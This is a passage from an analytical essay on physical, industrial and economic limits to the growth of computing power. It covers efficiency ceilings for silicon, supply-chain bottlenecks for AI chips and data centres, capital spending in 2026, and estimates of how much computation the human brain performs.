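In 2000, Lloyd applied these limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. He used the rate for flipping between two states, and the rate for long computations is half that. Nvidia's Rubin, a leading AI chip of 2026, does 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 4-bit numbers.

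Nobody could build the laptop. It would have to contain the energy of a 20-megaton nuclear explosion in one litre while computing. Its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and no known technology could control the particles in it. The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors as heat, and Lloyd calculates that it could radiate them away fast enough only if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would need 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the total output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the maximum further, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

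Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could do about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so it would have to work almost without erasing anything. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading even 10²³ bits one after another at a trillion bits per second would take thousands of years.

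Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would have to continue for 250 years to get from the laptops of 2000 to the "ultimate laptop", which computes as fast as physics allows, and he considered it highly unlikely to last that long. Markov finds limits of this kind too loose to constrain any practical computer.

### Growth at the speed of light

People can get around a limit per kilogram by using more matter. But nothing travels faster than light, so within a time t they can reach a volume of at most 4πc³t³/3, which grows only eightfold when t doubles. Sandberg uses this to show that exponential growth in physical resources has to end even if people colonise space.

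Growth proportional to t³ has a returns exponent of 2/3, so it is slower than exponential. Its doubling time lengthens from 23 years after a century to 230 years after a millennium. An exponential that doubles every 2.5 years would eventually overtake the sphere, however little of it people used at first.

The speed of light has little bearing on forecasts of computing growth for this century. Most of the matter in the solar system lies within about four light-hours of Earth, the distance to Neptune, and people use only a tiny fraction of it for computing.

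### Transistors, leakage and heat

Silicon chips will run into other limits much sooner. The name of the "3-nanometre" process no longer refers to a real dimension, and its neighbouring transistor gates are 48 nanometres apart. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the industry's 2022 roadmap projects that this distance will shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037. A given area would then hold 1.6 times as many transistors, whereas doubling the density every two years for 15 years would increase the number about 180 times.

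Transistors may be able to shrink further than the roadmap assumes. Estimates of the shortest possible gate range from 0.5 nanometres, about the spacing of silicon's crystal lattice, to 3 nanometres. Transistors are about five times as wide as their gates, so they might shrink to between 2.5 and 15 nanometres, which would allow three to nine more doublings in density. At such sizes, individual atoms matter. Markov describes insulating layers that were already only a few atoms thick in 2014, so a few missing atoms could change how a transistor worked.

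Current also leaks through thin layers. Ho and colleagues calculate that with older, flat transistors, a chip with the 80 billion transistors of Nvidia's H100 would waste 520 watts through leakage alone, compared with the H100's total power rating of 700 watts. Contrary to industry projections from the early 2000s, leakage did not become the main use of power by the end of that decade. In the 2010s, manufacturers cut it much further by redesigning the transistor as a thin fin with the gate wrapped around it. By the same calculation, 80 billion of these transistors would waste about 0.01 watts through leakage.

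Heat is harder to avoid now that Dennard scaling has ended. The H100 gives off 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports that the largest AI chips draw 1,000 to 1,200 watts, and Rubin draws about 2,000. Better cooling lets a chip use more power but doesn't increase its operations per joule.

### An efficiency ceiling for silicon

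Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum number of 4-bit operations that silicon chips could ever do per joule. Switching transistors and charging the wires between them use the most energy.

A transistor that used only Landauer's minimum would be unreliable, because heat could flip it at random. They therefore assume that each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, or about 10 to 350 times the minimum. They also assume that one operation takes 30 to 3,000 switches. The simplest 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch each time, and real chips need many more for control. The energy a wire uses depends on its length and on the square of the voltage. They assume 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per switch and 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

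With the middle value of every range (on a logarithmic scale), switching uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use about the same, so the chip would do roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew many random values from all the ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵, which is lower because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in each draw. The standard deviation is a factor of 5 in either direction.

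The estimate covers only digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of every switch as heat, so other designs might do better. But the calculation mostly counts wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching one bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), as much energy as 33 operations on 16-bit numbers. Whole computers will therefore probably level off below the limit for arithmetic alone.

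### How far a 2026 chip is from the limits

NVIDIA gives Rubin's top speed as 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, puts the chip's power draw at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts and peak speed, each operation takes 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips give a similar 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, also at peak speed. Sharma assumes that real AI work gets only about 10¹² operations per joule, a twenty-fifth of what the 2-kilowatt figure implies at peak speed.

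Comparing this with Landauer's minimum requires assuming how many bits one operation erases. The table uses Ho and colleagues' range for the number of switches per operation, assumes that each switch erases one bit, and adds the extreme case in which the whole operation erases only one bit.

| Assumption | Minimum energy per 4-bit operation | Rubin's energy use compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
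| 1 erasure | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 14 million times |
| 30 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | 460,000 times |
| 300 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 46,000 times |
| 3,000 erasures | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 4,600 times |
| Silicon ceiling | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 190 times |

Published estimates of the gap differ for the same reason. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts the energy use of AI hardware at 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ times the thermodynamic minimum, but that figure is for a whole token, which takes about a trillion operations. For a single switch, the paper gives a factor of 10³ to 10⁶.

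The silicon ceiling is far closer. Reaching it would take a 190-fold improvement, or 7.6 doublings. If efficiency keeps doubling every two years, the rate Epoch AI found for leading AI chips, Rubin's successors would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. One standard deviation either way gives a range from about 2037 to 2046.

Progress may already be slower than that rate implies. Rubin does about 2 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, around 40% more than the 1.4 trillion of the H100, which came out four years earlier in 2022. Much of Rubin's advantage comes from using shorter numbers, and the length of a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more.

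The ceiling also limits price-performance. Ho and colleagues estimate that a $30,000 H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If chips became free and electricity prices stayed the same, the total cost would fall 11-fold. They also estimate that the H100's energy efficiency could improve about 207-fold. Together, these changes could raise operations per dollar roughly 2,300-fold, or about 11 doublings.

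### What a ceiling does to each curve

Suppose some measure of computing can improve at most another millionfold, or about 20 doublings, and its doubling time is now 2.5 years. If growth is exponential, it will reach that limit in about 50 years.

On a hyperbola, the doubling time might also fall by 0.04 years each year, as in the invented record. It would reach zero after 2.5/0.04 = 62.5 years. The number of doublings by the time the doubling time has fallen to T is

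25 × ln(2.5/T)

because 1/0.04 is 25. For 20 doublings, T has to fall to 1.12 years, which takes a little over 34 years. The hyperbola therefore hits the ceiling 28 years before its formal singularity, and it stops at the same height as the exponential.

The same calculation for other ceilings shows how much the height matters:

| Room for improvement | Doublings | Years on the exponential | Years on the hyperbola |
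|---|---|---|---|
| 190-fold (silicon ceiling) | 7.6 | 19 | 16 |
| 46,000-fold (Landauer, 300 erasures) | 15.5 | 39 | 29 |
| Millionfold | 20 | 50 | 34 |
| 10³⁴-fold (Lloyd's laptop) | 113 | 282 | 61.8 |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth would reach a low physical limit within a few years of each other, because the hyperbola would have little time to accelerate, but the exponential would take centuries longer to reach a high one. Even a limit as high as Lloyd's would end hyperbolic growth about eight months before the singularity.

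These dates assume that growth continues at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, but growth that follows an S-curve slows down earlier. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI that automates AI research.

### Ways around the limits, and their costs

Forecasts of technical limits have been too pessimistic in some cases and too optimistic in others. Markov gives the example of a rule from optics that implied lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres couldn't print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Engineers distorted the printing masks so that the blurred image came out right, and extended the same lasers to 14-nanometre manufacturing. The chip industry, however, wrongly expected clock speeds of 10 gigahertz. Markov recommends looking for the assumption behind each limit, because engineers may find a way to avoid it.

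Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done without erasing any. The machine keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory without erasing anything. This approach, called reversible computing, needs extra steps and memory, and Lloyd notes that correcting errors still produces heat.

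Reversible circuits save energy by moving electric charge slowly and recovering it afterwards. In the simplest designs, running at a tenth of the speed cuts the energy wasted per operation to about a tenth, but doing the same work per second then takes ten times as many chips. At the H100's prices, an owner would spend $270,000 on extra chips to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing will save money only if chips become much cheaper relative to electricity. Markov adds that wires and the circuits that boost their signals use 30–60% of a conventional chip's energy, which reversible logic would not save. By 2014, superconducting circuits at 4 kelvins had dissipated less than Landauer's minimum, but they apparently couldn't scale to large sizes.

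Stacking layers of transistors shortens the wires and fits more transistors above the same area. Markov uses the finite speed of signals to estimate the benefit. In t steps, a signal can reach about t² processors on a flat chip and t³ in a solid block, so the processors can contribute at most about t³ operations on the flat chip and t⁴ in the block. A job that needs a million steps on the best flat machine would need about 32,000 in the block, so it would run about 32 times as fast. Markov calls this gain significant but not dramatic. Achieving it would require an unlimited number of layers, and their heat would have to escape through the block's surface.

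Devices that use light, electron spin or carbon nanotubes could break the assumptions behind the silicon ceiling. Markov found that promising devices often fail on scale, errors or communication. Quantum dots, for example, switch extremely fast but make it hard to send signals over a distance. Quantum computers speed up certain problems but not general tasks such as sorting. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* presents thermodynamic chips, which compute with physical processes such as random heat fluctuations, as a leading candidate for AI. Its contact author works at Normal Computing, which develops them.

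Specialised chips are the most proven option. Markov cites a 100-fold gain in speed for simulating biological molecules and a 500-fold gain in efficiency for decoding video. These gains come from removing overhead, so a designer can get most of them only once per task.

### Whether physics rules out machines beyond human level

Physics doesn't rule out human-level intelligence, because human brains exist. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts a brain's power consumption at about 20 watts. None of the limits above caps computation at the brain's level. They depend on energy, mass, volume and temperature, and a machine can have far more energy, mass and volume than a person's head.

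Energy efficiency isn't an obvious obstacle either. A 100-megawatt site uses as much power as 5 million brains, so its computers could be 5 million times less efficient than a brain and still match one. How many operations a brain performs is a separate question, and the answer is much less certain.

Hutter accepts that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but he argues that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that approaching those limits would still transform the world. He distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter computes ever more efficiently, from an outward one, in which ever more matter is turned into computers. A limit on efficiency would stop only the inward explosion, because people could still build more machines of the same efficiency, although each would need its own materials and power.

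Physical limits on computation don't determine how much intelligence a given number of operations can produce. Even an enormously powerful computer might lack the right software, while good software might need fewer operations than a brain. An argument that progress will stop below the human level must therefore rest on software, cost or supply, because the known physical limits don't support it.

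## Limits set by factories, materials, electricity and money

Physical limits allow roughly another 190-fold gain in the efficiency of silicon chips, but factories, power lines and data centres take years to expand. Some parts of the supply can grow quickly only by taking capacity from other customers.

The supply of the most advanced silicon wafers shows how such a limit can slow growth. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated that two million H100s, about as many as Nvidia might sell that year, would need only 5% of TSMC's capacity in its 5-nanometre process. The number of wafers used for AI chips could therefore double every year even if total capacity grew by only 15% a year. At those rates, AI chips would take up all the capacity after 5.4 years. Growth in their wafer supply would then fall from 100% a year to 15%, a slowdown that would not be visible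 in a chart of earlier years.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip begins as a silicon disc called a wafer, which goes through hundreds of steps over about three months in a chip factory. In the most demanding steps, lithography machines print the circuit pattern with extreme-ultraviolet light. The factory then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. Another plant mounts the dies on a shared base with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a process called advanced packaging. The packaged chips go into servers, and the servers go into a data centre with cooling and a power supply. The slowest of these stages determines how much computing power companies can install.

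| Link | Time needed to expand it |
|---|---|
| Lithography machines | more than a year from order to delivery |
| Chip factory | two to four years |
| Advanced packaging | about a year to double capacity |
| AI data centre | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt |
| Gas or solar power plant | under two years |
| Large transformers | up to two years |
| Connection of a new US power plant to the grid | about five years |
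| Transmission line | about ten years |

The figures for packaging and electricity come from Epoch AI's 2024 study, and those for data centres come from its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The estimated time to build gas plants is probably too short now, because manufacturers have since sold most of the turbines they will make for years ahead.

Packaging was an early bottleneck, although it is one of the quicker parts of the supply chain to expand. TSMC planned to increase its output from about 14,500 packaged wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 a month by the end of 2024. Even so, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of dies did not, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The Federal Reserve (2026) also says this memory becomes a tighter constraint as AI models grow. Two Korean companies, Samsung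 and SK Hynix, make about 70% of the world's DRAM and most of its high-bandwidth memory.

Lithography looks more vulnerable because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, and it gets their mirrors from a single supplier. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024, barely more than the 42 it sold in 2021. Since dies were not the bottleneck in 2025, these flat sales probably reflected demand more than ASML's ability to build machines. But if AI companies eventually need most of the advanced wafers, chipmakers will want many more machines at once, and ASML cannot supply them quickly.

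### Factory costs and scarce materials

According to Rock's law, also called Moore's second law, the cost of a leading chip factory doubles every four years. The law is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. Nagy and colleagues quote Steve Jurvetson, who in 2004 put the doubling time at three years.

Actual costs have risen more slowly. Intel announced a $3 billion factory in Arizona in 2005. By 2024 TSMC was planning to spend $65 billion on three factories in the same state, or nearly $22 billion each. The cost per factory had doubled about every 6.7 years, without adjusting for inflation. Under Rock's version a factory would have cost around $80 billion by 2024, and under Jurvetson's over $240 billion. The comparison is rough because the factories differ in size.

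A $22 billion factory is affordable for an industry whose largest customers spend over $700 billion a year. But TSMC has to keep a factory busy for years to recover its cost, and a boom in AI could end sooner. Capacity also grows more slowly than spending. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8%. Epoch AI extrapolates that if TSMC raised its spending by 50% a year, its capacity would grow by about 27% a year.

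Several materials come mostly from a few places, and accidents and politics have tested how much this matters:

- **Neon**, which some lithography lasers need. Two Ukrainian firms that made about half of the world's chip-grade supply stopped work after Russia's invasion in 2022. Prices rose several-fold, but chipmakers kept going with stockpiles and other suppliers.
- **High-purity quartz**, for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. Most of it comes from Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where a hurricane closed the mines in September 2024. They reopened within weeks, without a chip shortage.
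- **Photoresist**, the light-sensitive coating for lithography. Japanese firms make most of it, and Japan restricted exports to South Korea in 2019. Korean factories kept running.

Chip factories use small amounts of these materials and can afford to hold stocks or pay several times the usual price. None of the interruptions showed what would happen if a main supplier were unavailable for years.

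### Electricity

The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, and 485 TWh in 2025. In 2025 it projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, which would mean growth of 14% a year from the 2025 level.

Data centres will probably use more electricity than the agency projected unless the growth in AI chips slows. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts (GW) in January 2026. If their total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency 1.4-fold, they will need about 100 GW by January 2030. Running at 70% of full power, they would use more than 600 TWh a year. Adding what data centres already use for other purposes would bring the total above 1,000 TWh.

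Long waits for transmission lines are a bigger problem than the cost of power plants. Epoch AI calculated that building and running enough gas generation to power a $30,000 H100 would add about 20% to the cost of the chip, even with carbon capture. By 2030 the figure would be about 40%, because operations per dollar improve faster than operations per joule. Paying more would shorten a ten-year wait for a transmission line by much less than a company would like. The company can instead generate power on its own site, or spread a training run over several sites that draw on different parts of the grid.

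The largest data centres are still growing quickly. In September 2026, the largest was Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The construction schedule for the next few years suggests slower growth. The power of the largest site rose from 237 MW in August 2024 to 1,037 MW in October 2026, doubling about every 12 months. A trend that Epoch AI fitted in September gives a doubling time of ten months. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028, which implies a doubling time of about 17 months after October 2026. Growth may be faster than this, since the schedule includes only projects already under construction,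 and the fastest of them take just a year to reach a gigawatt.

Projects also run late. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW, including cooling and other overheads, in January 2026. Its later data put this in February or March. It also expected Fairwater to be complete by September 2027. The current completion date is about eight months later, although changes to the plan may explain part of the difference.

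### Capital spending in 2026

In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend at least $640 billion on buildings and equipment that year. Their plans rose to about $725 billion after the first-quarter results and were $720–745 billion in July. By the end of October the range was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, so supply limited its spending.

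Money is getting tighter too. Epoch AI found that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle had grown by 70% a year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, while the cash from their operations had grown by 23% a year. It calculated that, at those rates, spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026.

Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent $207 billion in that quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $19 billion left over. Over the first nine months, the four nearly broke even, spending $496.7 billion against operating cash of $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*.

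From now on, the companies can keep to the 70% trend only by borrowing, selling shares or using up their reserves. If both lines start at $700 billion in 2026, the gap between them reaches nearly $1 trillion a year by 2028. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027.

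It is uncertain whether investors will pay for this. The companies' combined market value fell by almost $900 billion after the October results. But a case study of Anthropic, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading AI companies. Even if investors have become warier of other companies, one with fast-growing revenue could still find lenders.

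### When spending runs into the size of the economy

World output is about $120 trillion a year. Planned spending of $730 billion by the four companies is therefore 0.61% of it. If output grows by 5% a year, including inflation, and spending grows at a rate g, spending reaches a share s of output after

ln(s/0.61%) / ln((1 + g)/1.05)

years. With g at 70%, its share grows 1.62-fold a year, so it takes 4.4 years to reach 5%.

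| Growth in spending per year | 1% of world output | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (trend since 2023) | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 40% | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 |
| 23% (growth of operating cash) | 2029 | 2039 | 2048 |

The starting figure is imprecise. For example, it includes Amazon's spending on warehouses and leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and every Chinese company. But this matters little on the 70% path, where a starting figure 50% larger would bring each date forward by only ten months.

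A 1% share of output would not be extraordinary. Epoch AI estimates that US investment in data centres and their equipment had already reached 1.4% of the country's output in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. A 20% share would be far harder to reach, because the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything, including homes, roads and factories, and computing would have to take most of that. The 70% trend will therefore almost certainly end before 2033.

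A shortage of electricity would probably end the growth of computing before a shortage of money did. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Five per cent of world output in 2030 would be about $7.4 trillion, enough for roughly 170 GW of new servers in a single year. That is more than a third of the 477 GW that all US power plants generated on average in 2023.

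Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year and investment in computing about 2.5-fold. Together, these increase computing power 3.75-fold a year, doubling it every 6.3 months. If investment could grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year after inflation, computing power would grow 1.55-fold a year and double every 19 months. Over ten years, it would increase 78-fold instead of 550,000-fold.

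Growth would still be exponential, at a third of the old pace, and better software would add to it. Counting improvements in algorithms, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

### How the 2024 forecast has fared

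Epoch AI's 2024 study asked whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would bring it to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as for GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest possible training run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
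| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps that must follow one another | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

It concluded that such a run was likely to be possible, and that electricity would become the limiting factor first, followed by chips.

The study's power forecast looks accurate so far. It predicted single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and the first have passed 1 GW four years early. It estimated that the training run would need 6 GW, after allowing for better chips, shorter number formats and longer training. Computing equipment would use about 4.8 GW of that, and overheads the rest. One site would reach this size in early 2029 if the record for site power keeps doubling every 12 months, or in late 2029 if it doubles every 17 months, as currently scheduled.

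Chip production is also on course. If the world's stock of AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s in January 2026, grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach almost 600 million by January 2030. A company that owned a fifth of that stock and used 80% of its share for training would have over 90 million, close to the study's central estimate of 100 million. A fifth is probably too much for one company, though, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. With a tenth of the chips, a company could still perform about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twice what the trend requires.

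The study did not consider whether companies would be willing to pay, which now looks like a more serious question than it did in 2024. Epoch AI's follow-up, *AI in 2030*, still considers growth to 2030 feasible, but lists regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Do shortages pass?

Economists usually expect high prices to end shortages by making it profitable to add supply and to use less. The best example in AI is chip packaging. When chips were selling faster than TSMC could package them, it set out to more than double its packaging capacity within a year. Companies have also shortened building times under pressure, and xAI planned to take Colossus 2 from a building site to a gigawatt in 12 months. On this view, the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 will end in the same way and hardly affect the long-term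 curve.

The opposing view is that fixing one shortage exposes another that takes longer to fix. A company can finish a data centre in two years and then wait five for a grid connection. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and this may continue.

The evidence supports the first view for parts of the supply chain that take a year or two to expand, such as packaging, and the second for transmission lines and grid connections, where years of high demand have not shortened waiting times. Neither view implies that computing power can double every few weeks, as hyperbolic growth would eventually require.

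### Building times as a floor

A long building time does not by itself make growth slow. If a round of construction takes two years and multiplies capacity by four, capacity doubles once a year on average. The shortest possible doubling time is

T/log₂(m)

where T is the length of a round and m is the largest factor by which one round can multiply capacity. Suppliers keep m down, because a builder can't install ten times as many transformers unless someone makes them, and the transformer factories take time to expand too.

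Companies can avoid part of this delay by starting the next data centre before the last one is finished, if they can foresee how much computing they will need. In a feedback loop, however, each round needs the previous round's machines to help design the next chips or earn the money to buy them, so the building time is part of the generation time.

In the invented record, the doubling time falls to zero in 2050. Suppose construction keeps it from falling below six months. It then reaches six months in mid-2037 and stays there, so growth is exponential from then on.

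| Shortest possible doubling time | Year the floor takes effect | Doublings from 2000 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2025 | 42 |
| 6 months | 2037 | 60 |
| 3 months | 2043 | 77 |
| no floor | never | infinite |

Cutting the shortest possible doubling time from a year to six months adds about 17 doublings by 2050, or 165,000 times as much computing power. AI might help to shorten this minimum by speeding up design work, permits and eventually construction.

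## Comparing computing power with the human brain

To predict the date of human-level machine intelligence from a curve of computing power, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing power it requires. The oldest approach is to estimate how many operations the human brain performs per second, then use the curve to find when a machine that powerful will become affordable. Published estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude.

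### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina because programmers had already written software that did part of its job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes it as a sheet of nerve tissue that reports edges and motion at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such report, so matching the retina takes

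1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that share, and if it were one part in 3,000, the same match would support an estimate of 10¹⁶ instructions per second.

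Scaling up from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls a figure of 10¹² from the early 1970s, based on a count of switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons tend to be larger in the brain than in the retina, and that change alone raised the estimate tenfold.

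### Counting synapses and spikes

Kurzweil counted connections. His 2001 essay gives the brain 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and has every connection do 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 1,000 × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

This is 200 times Moravec's estimate. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil gave each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which also works out to 200 per second. That is a connection's maximum rate, and the average is probably far lower.

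The most thorough review is Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Joseph Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method multiplies three numbers:

- 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons;
- 0.1 to 1 spikes (electrical pulses) arriving at each synapse per second;
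- 1 to 100 FLOPs to model the effect of each spike.

The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike adds a fixed amount to the voltage of the receiving neuron, and the upper figure of 100 FLOPs per spike allows for more complicated effects. Carlsmith thinks the same range plausibly covers learning, and that other kinds of signalling in the brain add little.

The assumed average firing rate can greatly change an estimate of the brain's computing power. Many older estimates used about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith prefers a much lower rate, mainly because spikes use energy. According to a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Recordings from living brains may suggest higher rates because they tend to pick up the most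 active cells. Some experts still use 10 per second, which would raise the top of Carlsmith's range tenfold, to 10¹⁸. If Kurzweil had assumed that each connection works once a second instead of 200 times, his estimate would have been 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's.

Neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) scales this up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, but treats the result as weak evidence. Landauer's principle suggests an upper bound, since a brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

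Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These figures estimate what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in a bridge, which shows that this many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how few would do.

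### How much the target matters

Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose that $1,000 buys 10¹³ FLOP/s today and that price-performance now doubles in 2.5 years. The table shows how long it would take to reach each target in two cases: if the doubling time stays constant, and if it falls by 0.04 years each year, as in the invented record.

| Target for a $1,000 machine | Years, constant doubling time | Years, falling doubling time | Difference |
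|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 8.3 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 16.6 | 14.6 | 2.0 |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 24.9 | 20.5 | 4.4 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 33.2 | 25.8 | 7.4 |

The choice of curve changes the date by at most 7.4 years. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power changes the date by 33 years on the exponential and about 26 on the hyperbola. A single tenfold error, such as a firing rate of 10 instead of 1, shifts the date by 8.3 years on the exponential, more than the choice of curve does. In this example, better neuroscience would improve the forecast more than a better fit to the hardware record.

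Kurzweil argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is true on his own curve, where the doubling time is about 0.9 years by 2023, so a tenfold error shifts the dates by only three years. But the argument holds only if computing accelerates as he expected.

### How the hardware dates turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil both predicted when supercomputers and $1,000 computers would match the brain.

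| Forecast | Operations per second | Predicted date | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, supercomputers | 10¹⁴ | by about 2008 | 2005 |
| Moravec, $1,000 computers | 10¹⁴ | 2020s | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, supercomputers | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2010 | 2012 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 computers | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 to 2023 | not yet |

Moravec's date for cheap hardware was about right. In 2023, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card gave roughly 8 × 10¹³ single-precision FLOP/s per $1,000, which is slightly below his threshold, but above it after adjusting for inflation. The date when hardware reached the threshold is uncertain by several years, because an instruction is not the same as a FLOP and a graphics card is not a complete computer. His forecast also allowed for a slowdown. AI programs typically had 500 million instructions per second available in 1998, and doubling that every year would have reached the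 threshold by 2016.

Kurzweil's date for cheap hardware was too early. In 2023, $1,000 computers fell short of his threshold by a factor of about 250 in single precision, or about 50 if 8-bit operations count. The 8-bit estimate uses a figure for Nvidia's RTX 4090 from the comments on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*. If price-performance keeps growing at 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI measured for AI chips, $1,000 computers will cross the threshold between 2033 and 2037.

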